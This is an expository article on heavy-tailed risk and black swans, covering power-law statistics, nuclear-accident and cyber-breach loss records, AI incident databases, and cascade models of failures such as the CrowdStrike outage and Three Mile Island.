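# Heavy-tailed risk, technology forecasting and bias in policy judgement

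## What are heavy tails and black swans?

A heavy-tailed risk has rare, very large losses that are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve. When the tail is heavy enough, a single event can do more harm than all the others combined. Whether the harms of technology are heavy-tailed matters for policy because most forecasts start from past events, and a long run of small accidents is poor evidence about a large one. Voters and ministers judge from the same record and add their own errors. The subject draws on statistics, forecasting research, psychology and political science. The statistics come first because the rest depends on a few statistical terms.

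### Bell curves and power laws

Human height has a typical value, and nobody's height is very far from it. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman compares the tallest and shortest men in the Guinness Book of Records, who were 272 and 57 centimetres tall, a ratio of 4.8. Town populations vary far more. New York had 8 million inhabitants at the 2000 census and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000.

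Heights roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations, a unit based on how spread out the values are. On a bell curve, the chance of a large deviation shrinks faster and faster as the deviation grows. About one value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, but only about one in 32,000 lies more than four above it, which makes the second about 700 times rarer. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb compares three standard deviations with six. The chance of a value that far above the average falls from about one in 740 to about one in a billion, a factor of more than a million.

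A power law behaves differently. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss X exceeds some size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^alpha, for x above m

where m is the smallest loss to which the law applies and alpha, the tail exponent, sets how fast large events become rare. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^alpha, and it does so wherever one starts. Taleb illustrates this with a table of wealth: one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million. Each doubling divides the number by four, so alpha is 2, and by the same rule one person in 64,000 has more than $32 million. A lower alpha means a heavier tail. (Newman writes the law for the density of the distribution, which makes his exponent larger by one than the alpha used here.)

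Few real quantities follow the power-law formula over their whole range, so Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use a looser version. It allows a slowly varying factor to replace the constant, and the power dominates for large x. Other distributions can have heavy tails too. Newman warns that skewed distributions other than the power law can also span several orders of magnitude, such as the number of birds in each North American species.

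The difference matters in practice when losses add up. Taleb points out that if two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. But if their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000. With a heavy tail, an enormous total usually comes from one enormous item. An insurer can't spread a loss like that across many customers the way it spreads moderate losses.

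Bad days are still rare in a heavy-tailed process, which looks calmer than a bell curve most of the time. In a bell curve, 68 per cent of values fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb puts the share at between 75 and 95 per cent when the tails are about as fat as those of financial markets. A quiet record is therefore weak evidence of a thin tail.

### When the average has no limit

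Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a hazard's smallest loss is $1 million and we sort its events into bands, each covering losses ten times larger than the one before, the formula gives the following:

| Size of loss | Share of events, alpha = 2 | Added to expected loss, alpha = 2 | Share of events, alpha = 0.7 | Added to expected loss, alpha = 0.7 |
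|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 million | 99% | $1.8 million | 80% | $2.3 million |
| $10–100 million | 0.99% | $180,000 | 16% | $4.6 million |
| $100 million–1 billion | 0.0099% | $18,000 | 3.2% | $9.2 million |
| $1–10 billion | 0.000099% | $1,800 | 0.64% | $18 million |

When alpha is 2, events ten times larger are 100 times rarer, so each band in the table adds a tenth as much expected loss as the band above it. The total therefore converges to $2 million, and ignoring every loss above $100 million would barely change the average.

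With alpha at 0.7, events ten times larger are only about 5 times rarer, because 10^0.7 is close to 5. Each band of events does ten times the damage at about a fifth of the frequency, so it adds about twice as much to the mean as the band before it, and the sum grows without limit. At an alpha of exactly 1, events ten times larger are ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount and the sum still grows without limit. A power law therefore has an infinite mean whenever alpha is 1 or less.

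As alpha falls towards 1, the worst events account for a rapidly growing share of total loss. A formula of Newman's gives this share for any alpha above 1. At an alpha of 2, the worst 1 per cent of events cause 10 per cent of all loss, and at 1.1 they cause about two thirds of it.

The St. Petersburg paradox, an old coin game, lies on the border between tails that give a finite average and tails that give an infinite one. As Chen and Wang describe it, the player tosses a fair coin until the first tail, and a tail on toss number n pays 2^n dollars. The chance of that is 1 in 2^n, so each possible payout adds one dollar to the expected winnings. There are infinitely many possible payouts, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Much of the puzzle disappears if the house limits the payout. With a limit of 2^30 dollars, a little over $1 billion,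 the expected winnings are $31.

Real losses have ceilings too, because the world contains a finite amount of money and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Chen and Wang defend using models with an infinite mean for such losses because these models often fit the data better, and they list fitted exponents below 1 for several kinds of catastrophe. A modeller can cut the model off at some maximum, but the result may then depend heavily on the maximum chosen.

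The example above shows how heavily the average can depend on the assumed worst case. If losses are capped at $1 billion, so that anything worse counts as $1 billion, the expected loss with alpha at 0.7 is $24 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion increases it to $208 million. With alpha at 2, the expected loss is $2 million under either cap. The infinite mean is therefore better taken as a warning that the average depends on an assumption about the worst case, which the data may be unable to check. It need not mean that damage can be infinite. Any actual sample has a finite average, as Newman says, but that average is not a reliable guide to the next sample, and collecting more data helps slowly if at all.

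There is always some doubt about whether the model is right. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reviews cases in which infinite-mean models fit better than finite-mean ones, but notes that nobody can be sure any real dataset came from such a model. Extreme events can also be larger than their power law predicts when a different mechanism produces them. Researchers call these events dragon kings.

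### Black swans

Europeans assumed that all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697. Taleb named a kind of event after them, and his *Prologue to The Black Swan* (reproduced by the University of St Andrews) gives it three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

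Two of these attributes concern what people believe before and after the event. Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on the observer. Taleb's stock example is the turkey, for whom the day of slaughter is a black swan, though not for the butcher, who planned it. Similarly, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers.

Choosing the wrong statistical model can put an observer in the turkey's position. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners, by Taleb's account, blamed a market move of ten standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the chance of such a move is around 1 in 10^23. Taleb puts it at 1 in 203 under a power law of the same scale with an alpha of 2, so someone using that model would have found the move unpleasant but familiar in kind. After such a loss, almost any initial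 doubt about the bell curve is enough to conclude that the model was probably wrong, rather than that the partners were unlucky.

### Known odds, unknown odds and the unimagined

A heavy tail is therefore a feature of how losses are distributed, whereas a black swan is an event that somebody failed to expect. Taleb himself stresses that fat tails (his term for heavy tails) do not create black swans, though they make the consequences worse. People who speak loosely of "black swan risk" tend to confuse three conditions that call for different kinds of caution.

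In one of them, people know the distribution, including its heavy tail. They cannot tell when the next large loss will come, but they can state the chance that it will exceed a given size. The coin game is an example, since its odds are known even though its average payout does not settle on a fixed value.

Sometimes people know that an event can happen but cannot put a number on its chance. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, which is now called Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all yellow or all black. The chance of drawing red is one in three, but the player cannot calculate the chance of drawing yellow without knowing the colour of the other 60.

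Sometimes an event occurs that nobody had conceived of, like drawing something other than a ball from an urn thought to hold only balls. The list of possible outcomes was incomplete, so one could not have expressed ignorance by assigning equal probability to every possibility.

In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) develop a classification along these lines for financial regulators. White swans are high-impact events with known odds, grey swans are known events with unknown odds, and black swans are events nobody has conceived of. They class both grey and black swans as Knightian uncertainty. Insurers and traders can price risks with known odds, but they tend to misprice those with unknown odds and do not price those nobody has conceived of.

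Barth and Schreft use "grey swan" for events whose odds are unknown. Taleb uses it slightly differently, for large, rare deviations that remain consistent with the statistical properties of the process, so that a person with the right distribution could have given rough odds. Both uses share the meaning most people have in mind, which is a rare, high-impact event that people knew was possible but thought unlikely.

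Barth and Schreft also want to define black swans without reference to the observer. They count an event as a black swan if it overturned the common understanding of how the world works, even if some individual had imagined it beforehand. This would appeal to a regulator, who needs a category that does not change from one analyst to the next. But the definition is hard to apply even to their own examples. They class the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, the SARS outbreak of 2003 as a grey one and the H1N1 pandemic of 2009 as a white one. Other writers they cite called COVID-19 grey, and Taleb called it white because he thought a pandemic was sure to come sooner or later. The disagreement is partly about whether the common understanding is the epidemiologist's or the bond trader's, so the classification still depends on the observer. Taleb's definition, which is relative to the observer,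 is less convenient but seems harder to avoid.

### Ruin and existential risk

Ruin is a loss that no later gains can make up for. Traders call the point of ruin an absorbing barrier, because whoever reaches it cannot leave. Expected loss is the wrong measure for ruin, because it treats a large loss as a bigger version of a small one.

Taleb explains the difference with a casino. If a hundred people gamble for a day and the 28th goes bankrupt, the 29th is unaffected, and the average over the hundred fairly describes the game. If one person gambles for a hundred days and goes bankrupt on day 28, that person cannot play the remaining days, so the average over people does not describe what happens to one person over time.

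A made-up bet shows how far the average outcome can differ from the typical one. Each year, the player has a 90 per cent chance of doubling their whole fortune and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected fortune grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, so after twenty years it is over 127,000 times the original. Yet by then about 88 players in 100 have nothing. The average is high because the remaining 12 or so each have about a million times what they started with.

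Small chances of ruin also add up over time. A yearly chance of one in a thousand becomes nearly 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Taleb concludes that repeated exposure to even a tiny risk of ruin ends in ruin. That is true if the yearly chance stays constant. If it falls fast enough from year to year, the total chance can level off below 100 per cent, so people may survive a temporary period of danger even if they would not survive the same danger indefinitely.

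What counts as ruin depends on the unit considered. A bankruptcy can ruin a firm without ruining the economy, and a person's death leaves their family and town in existence. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It differs in kind from the risk of a global catastrophe, which is worldwide harm that humanity survives. Extinction is the largest possible value in a distribution of deaths, but it is also ruin for everyone at once and leaves no one to revise the estimate. Taleb observes that existential disasters are necessarily absent from past data.

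## Are the harms of technology heavy-tailed?

The harms of nuclear power and computer networks, which have the most closely studied loss records, are probably heavy-tailed. Most estimates of alpha are below 1, the range in which a few events account for most of the total loss and the average does not converge as more events are recorded. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because each study uses only a few dozen to a few hundred large events, and Didier Sornette, a risk researcher at ETH Zurich, co-wrote most of the studies. There seems to be no published estimate of how harms from AI are distributed.

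### Nuclear accidents

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) analysed 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had gathered them from archives and press reports, counting any event that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1, and the estimate was stable for thresholds above $30 million.

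In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette extended the list to 174 events from 1946 to 2014. Their damage figures include clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million for each death. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, alpha was between 0.5 and 0.6, and stayed in that range as they raised the threshold towards $1 billion.

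Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear events fell from 3.6 a year to slightly more than 2 after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, while the shape of the tail stayed the same. With a longer list of events, Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of losses changed around 1980, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The median loss among accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Before 1980, the chance of a large loss had fallen off exponentially, far faster than under a power law. Perhaps the industry learned to prevent moderate accidents but not the worst ones. Better reporting of small accidents may also explain some of the fall in the median.

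### How much the largest event adds

When alpha is below 1, the largest event on record makes up about 1 − alpha of the total, on average. The largest loss among n events grows roughly as n^(1/alpha). If alpha is 2, the largest loss grows as the square root of n while the total grows in proportion to n, so the largest event's share shrinks towards zero. If alpha is below 1, the largest loss grows faster than n and makes the total grow just as fast, so its share stays about the same as the record gets longer.

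The rule puts the largest event's share of total damage at 30 per cent for an alpha of 0.7 and 45 per cent for 0.55. In the nuclear record, the Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost $166 billion, nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 events. Wheatley and Sornette (2015) point out in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* that a share of 60 per cent corresponds to an alpha of 0.4.

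That figure is only a rough estimate, because the rule describes an average over many possible records and a single record can be far from it. Without Fukushima, Chernobyl would be the largest event, at $32 billion, and would make up a little under 30 per cent of the remaining damage. An analyst applying the rule in 2010, before the accident at Fukushima, would therefore have estimated alpha at about 0.7, and a year later at 0.4.

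### Dragon kings

Fukushima may lie far out on the same power law as the smaller accidents, or it may be a dragon king, produced by a separate mechanism. If one power law covers every accident, large accidents start out like small ones and can't be told apart from them in advance. A separate mechanism, such as a threshold beyond which operators lose control, might give some warning, and engineers could try to block that mechanism.

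To test for dragon kings, researchers take the logarithm of each loss. This turns a power law into an exponential distribution, which appears as a straight line on a suitable chart. They fit the line to the ordinary events and check whether the largest lie further above it than chance would explain. Wheatley and Sornette judge chance by simulating 50,000 samples that contain no dragon kings and counting how often the largest events stand out as much as the real ones do. If the two largest events are about the same size, however, the test can miss both, because neither looks unusual next to the other. For a tight cluster of outliers, Wheatley and Sornette therefore add a separate bell curve to the model and test whether it improves the fit.

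Radiation releases contain such a cluster. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union each released roughly a hundred or more times as much as the next largest event. Wheatley and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the cluster, meaning that chance alone would improve the fit this much about 4 per cent of the time. Wheatley and Sornette give 0.01 for what appears to be the same fitted model. Both figures are based on 15 releases. With 20 releases, the p-value rises to 0.06. A more general dragon-king test is not significant in either sample, though it is poorly suited to clusters.

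Three Mile Island is also an odd member of the cluster. It ranks above Fukushima on the radiation scale used for the test, yet Sornette and colleagues left it out of their own count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The cluster has only four events, so removing one would matter to the test.

The evidence from financial damage is weaker still. Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan lie above the line. With their sizes set aside, the remaining losses give an alpha of 0.61, with p-values around 0.1. The five largest losses give an alpha of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.19. The tail may therefore get heavier towards the top, but five losses are too few to be sure.

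These tests also raise false alarms when the assumed curve is slightly wrong. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events from a distribution with no dragon kings and a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assume. About half the time, a standard check failed to detect the error. In those cases, tests designed to give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time gave one 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A dragon king among nuclear accidents is plausible, but the case for one isn't strong.

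### What safety engineers expected

Engineers normally estimate a reactor's risk using probabilistic safety assessment rather than past accidents. They list the ways that equipment and operators can fail, arrange them in trees of causes and consequences, and combine their probabilities. For typical existing reactors, the estimated frequency of core damage is once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and a large early release of radioactivity is estimated to happen about a tenth as often.

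Sornette and colleagues compared these figures with the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years accumulated worldwide by 2012. Even the most pessimistic of the usual estimates implied only about one core-damage accident and 0.1 large releases over that period. There had actually been three to five core-damage accidents, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three, and two to four large releases.

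Since those are very small numbers, Sornette and colleagues also compared the full range of losses. For accidents costing more than $1 billion, the safety studies' frequencies were too low by a factor of about 100. Small errors can produce a gap that large. Their simple model of escalating accidents reproduced the engineers' curve when damage had a 90 per cent chance of spreading to the next stage and grew by 5 per cent each time it spread. With values of 95 per cent and 10 per cent, the model reproduced the accident record.

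Defenders of safety assessment reasonably reply that the predicted curve comes from an American study of the 1970s. Specialists already accept that such curves may understate extreme events. Many assessments cover only faults that begin inside the plant, and they consider one reactor at a time. Their main purpose is to find weak points in a particular design, which they do well. But these limits exclude the kind of accident that dominates the total, such as Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami disabled several reactors at once. A minister who takes such a study's result as the whole risk will badly underestimate it, even if the engineers never meant the result to be used that way.

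### How firm is the nuclear result?

Curves other than a power law can also fit the losses. When Wheatley and colleagues pooled the 100 accidents above $20 million from the whole period, a single power law fitted badly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve and the average is always finite, did about as well as two power laws joined at $800 million. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the single power law's bad fit to mixing accidents from before and after 1980. That is plausible, but it means the case for an alpha near 0.55 depends on splitting the record at 1980.

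The two curves that fit the pooled record give fairly similar odds for accidents of a size already seen. The fitted values imply that about one accident in 450 would cost at least as much as Fukushima under the joined power laws, and one in 600 under the lognormal. The gap widens for larger accidents. The odds of an accident at least ten times as costly as Fukushima are about one in 3,300 under the power laws and one in 13,000 under the lognormal. Even under the power laws, the pooled record can't rule out a finite average. That would require an alpha above 1, and the upper power law has an alpha of 0.87 with a standard error of 0.16.

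The damage figures are another weakness. They come from official documents, company reports and English-language news, and Sornette and colleagues warned that the earlier database was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. If every cost were wrong by the same factor, alpha would not change, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Errors confined to the few largest accidents would distort the estimate of alpha.

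Newer reactors may be safer than the record implies, because most of the accidents happened at older designs. Engineers estimate that the new type of reactor built in Finland would suffer core damage about twice in a million reactor-years, but that type has not run nearly long enough to test the estimate. Accidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, so learning helps, although Wheatley and colleagues note that the reforms after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did not thin the tail.

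Damage must also have a ceiling, so the true average is finite, but it depends on where that ceiling is, which nobody knows. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, Wheatley and colleagues' model gives an average of $1.5 billion for accidents that cost more than $20 million. A ceiling ten times higher gives $5.4 billion, and one a hundred times higher gives $20 billion. The model predicts about one such accident a year worldwide, so these are also rough yearly averages. An accident that left New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars, so the highest ceiling is not absurd. A separate version of the model, with a still heavier tail for the largest accidents, gives a 50 per cent chance of another loss on the scale of Fukushima within 50 years, though Wheatley and colleagues call this estimate extremely uncertain.

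### Data breaches and cyber losses

More events have been recorded for computer crime. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 people's records, alpha was 0.7 ± 0.1. Above that threshold, a more flexible curve that allowed a thinner tail fitted no better than the power law. The pattern was the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical organisations.

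In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from January 2007 to April 2015. Their estimate of alpha fell steadily over the period, from 0.57 to 0.37. The number of these large breaches per year hardly changed, so the increase in risk came from their size. They made up fewer than 10 per cent of all incidents but accounted for more than 99 per cent of the records taken. The study had to leave out nearly 40 per cent of the incidents in the database because they had no recorded size.

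The same data gave an estimated maximum of about 200 million records for a single breach, and the model projected that this maximum would rise by half over the next five years. Later in 2016, Yahoo disclosed a breach of at least 500 million accounts. Some maximum must exist, but a sample that does not yet include the largest events is a poor basis for estimating it.

The harm per stolen record also varies. Chen and Wang cite estimates of alpha between 0.6 and 0.7 for financial losses from cyber incidents. They also cite a study of banks' operational losses, a broader category that includes fraud and human error as well as failed systems. Its exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the usual confidence level.

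In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) made a newer estimate using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to pick out incidents that hit at least two organisations and found more than 150, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted many companies in 2024. Incidents ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to an alpha between about 0.7 and 0.85.

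Size here means the number of organisations that filed claims, because insured losses stop at the policy limit and many claims were still open. This number is only a rough guide to cost. Other researchers had classed four incidents in the sample as catastrophes, and all four ranked in the top ten by number of claimants, but one ranked seventh. If costs rise faster than the number of claimants, the tail of financial losses is heavier than estimated.

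Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data. They expect one about every 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, and argue that insurers already face losses of similar size from other hazards. If the extrapolation holds, a heavy tail doesn't by itself make a risk uninsurable.

| Harm measured | Events and period | Threshold | Alpha | Source |
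|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of nuclear accidents | 99 events, 1952–2009 | $30 million | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Sornette and colleagues |
| Cost of nuclear accidents | 59 events, after 1980 | $20 million | 0.5–0.6 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Personal records lost | 956 events, 2000–2008, including those below the threshold | 70,000 records | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Personal records lost | 619 events, 2007–2015 | 50,000 records | 0.57 falling to 0.37 | Wheatley and colleagues |
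| Organisations hit by shared cyber incidents | over 150 events, 2020–2024 | two organisations | about 0.7–0.85 | Henderson and colleagues |

These tails are very heavy, even compared with those of other disasters. Wheatley and Sornette estimate an alpha of 1.05 for deaths in epidemics since 1960 that killed more than 300 people, and alphas between 4.1 and 4.8 for sharp falls in stock-index futures within a single day.

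### Benefits have heavy tails too

Technology's gains are also very uneven. Most patents earn little or nothing, and a small number account for much of the total value. The average value of past inventions can therefore understate what the next one might be worth, just as the average harm from past accidents can understate how bad the next disaster might be. Anyone who considers only the extreme harms will be too hostile to new technology.

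The tails of benefit and harm don't simply cancel out, though. An investor who backs a hundred inventions can lose the whole stake on 99 of them and still profit from the last, but only if each failure costs no more than the stake. If one invention can ruin everybody, the successes can't make up for it.

### What is known about AI

AI incident databases have grown quickly, but they mostly count or grade events, and estimating a tail exponent requires data on how much harm each event caused. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) screened hundreds of millions of news records in several languages, grouped reports of the same event into incidents, and classified the incidents by, for example, domain and level of risk. These classes don't measure the amount of harm. The number of reports about each incident wouldn't measure it either, since a minor scandal involving a famous company can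 attract far more coverage than a costly fault in a warehouse.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades the severity of ten kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that these ratings only give an order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. A scale with a top level also hides differences in the tail. The official scale for nuclear events stops at 7, and Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a rating of nearly 11 to fit the relation between rating and cost in the other accidents they studied.

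The available severity ratings are mostly low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers incidents with autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025, and 96 per cent of them were rated negligible or minor. Only three incidents were rated substantial. These ratings are consistent with a heavy tail as well as a thin one. Under a power law with an alpha of 0.7, 96 per cent of events are less than 100 times as large as the smallest.

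Incident databases also differ in what they count. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD's monitor counts only events in which an AI system led to harm and lists hazards separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats under-reporting as so common that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

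Researchers who model AI losses have had to assume how heavy the tail is. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process without AI, such as conventional warehouse automation. The modeller then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Until real data are available, experts estimate both that probability and the heaviness of the tail. This is a sensible way to explore what might happen to a supply chain, but any catastrophic losses in the simulation result from the tail the modeller assumed.

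Among the losses that have been measured, cyber losses are probably the most similar to those AI could cause. A fault in an AI model that thousands of firms rely on could disrupt them all at once, much as the CrowdStrike update did. That is a good reason to suspect a heavy tail, but it isn't enough to estimate alpha.

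## How do interactions turn small faults into extreme outcomes?

We can detect a heavy tail from loss records, but we need other evidence to explain it. One explanation is that serious accidents come from interactions, in which a fault that would do little harm alone combines with another fault or sets off a chain of further failures. This matters for AI because engineers can look for such mechanisms before there is a loss record to study.

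### Untested combinations

A system of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If each test takes a minute, testing every component alone takes less than two hours. Testing every pair takes three and a half days, every triple 16 weeks, and every group of four about seven and a half years. Doubling the number of components gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples.

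Most combinations are harmless, and good design keeps many parts from affecting each other. Researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, found in 2004 that one or two settings were enough to trigger most of the software faults they examined, and none needed more than six. Testers can therefore catch most faults without trying every combination, but only if they know which conditions to vary.

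The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 came from a combination that nobody had tested. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files of rules describing suspicious behaviour.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied data for these fields provided only 20 values, according to SC Magazine UK's report on the company's own analysis. The program that checked new rules before release missed the mismatch because it was written to expect all 21 values. This did no harm for months because the rules had a wildcard in the last field, which allowed any value, so the software never had to read the missing one.

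On 19 July the company sent out two more rules. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. When the software looked for that value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers were caught in a loop of restarts. It took ten days to restore about 99 per cent of them, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

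The missing value and the new rule caused crashes only in combination. The outage was so large because millions of computers ran the same software and CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages. All of those computers already had the fault, so it didn't have to spread between them. A single test of the 21st field would have exposed the problem, but before the outage that was one of a great many tests someone could have written.

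### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't see directly, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

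Perrow thought that a complex system needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but that a tightly coupled one needs fixed procedures that everyone follows immediately. He doubted that any organisation could do both well.

His main example was Three Mile Island. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened, as intended, and then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the operators were misled by a water gauge into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

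Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are common. He blamed most disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, on simpler failures. His theory is hard to test because it predicts no particular accident rate and analysts disagree about which systems are complex or tightly coupled.

Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, also disputed the main example. He saw the Three Mile Island accident as a failure to learn from a known problem. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, though the core survived. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

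### How cascades grow

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Outcomes vary widely around the average. The table assumes that each failure causes a random number of others, drawn from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

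| R | Expected number of failures | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Cascades that reach 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | fewer than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

Even when each failure causes an average of 0.99 further failures (R = 0.99), about three quarters of cascades stop at ten failures or fewer, but a few grow so large that the average is 100. Someone who had watched several cascades stop early could hardly tell whether R was 0.9 or 0.99, although the expected damage is ten times greater at 0.99.

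As R approaches 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with an alpha of 0.5 over a widening range. The pattern holds up to a few hundred failures when R is 0.9 and into the tens of thousands when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, some cascades grow until nothing is left to fail, including about 18 per cent of them when R is 1.1.

R can also change during an accident, as it probably did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program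 sold faster.

At the worst point, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts. Every program worked as its owner had designed it to. The exchange's automatic safeguard then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, providing the slack that a tightly coupled system lacks, and the price began to recover.

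### A cascade model of reactor accidents

Sornette and colleagues applied a simpler cascade model to nuclear losses. In this model, an accident is a single chain of stages, and another safety barrier breaks at each stage. Damage has a probability β of spreading from one stage to the next, and each new stage adds Λ times as much damage as the one before.

When Λ is above 1, damage grows by a constant factor at each stage while the chance of getting that far shrinks by a constant factor. The result is a power law:

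alpha = |ln β| / ln Λ

A β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05 reproduce the engineers' curve and give an alpha of about 2.2. A β of 0.95 and a Λ of 1.10 reproduce the accident record and give an alpha of 0.54. With the engineers' values, a large accident must pass through about 14 more stages for its damage to double, and only 22 per cent of such accidents get that far. With the values fitted to the record, doubling takes about seven more stages, and 69 per cent of large accidents get through them.

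Raising either number alone to its recorded value would lower the engineers' alpha to about 1.1, which still gives a finite average. Raising both would lower it to well below 1, which makes the average infinite.

If Λ is below 1 in this model, each stage adds less damage than the one before, and the total can't exceed a fixed maximum however long the chain continues. A long chain therefore isn't enough by itself to produce a power law. Engineers can thin the tail by limiting the damage at each stage, even when they can't stop an accident from spreading.

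The model is a rough sketch, and its stages don't correspond to particular events in a reactor. Many other processes also produce power laws, so a good fit doesn't prove that cascades caused the losses. Sornette and colleagues conjecture that β is close to 1 because people optimise the systems they design. The model's most useful result is that the tail depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure precisely.

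### Thresholds

Some systems take increasing stress with little visible change until they pass a limit. A power line near its maximum load still delivers electricity normally. If the load rises slightly above the maximum, a protective switch may disconnect the line, and its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then disconnect too. When a system passes its limit, R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, can jump from nearly zero to above 1.

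Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a theoretical model of such a jump in an AI system. A single quantity, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, varies at random. There is no loss until it exceeds a critical value, when the system jumps to a different state and causes harm. Perrier argues that the chance of an extreme loss is then almost the same as the chance of exceeding the critical value, so developers should find such quantities and keep them well below their critical values.

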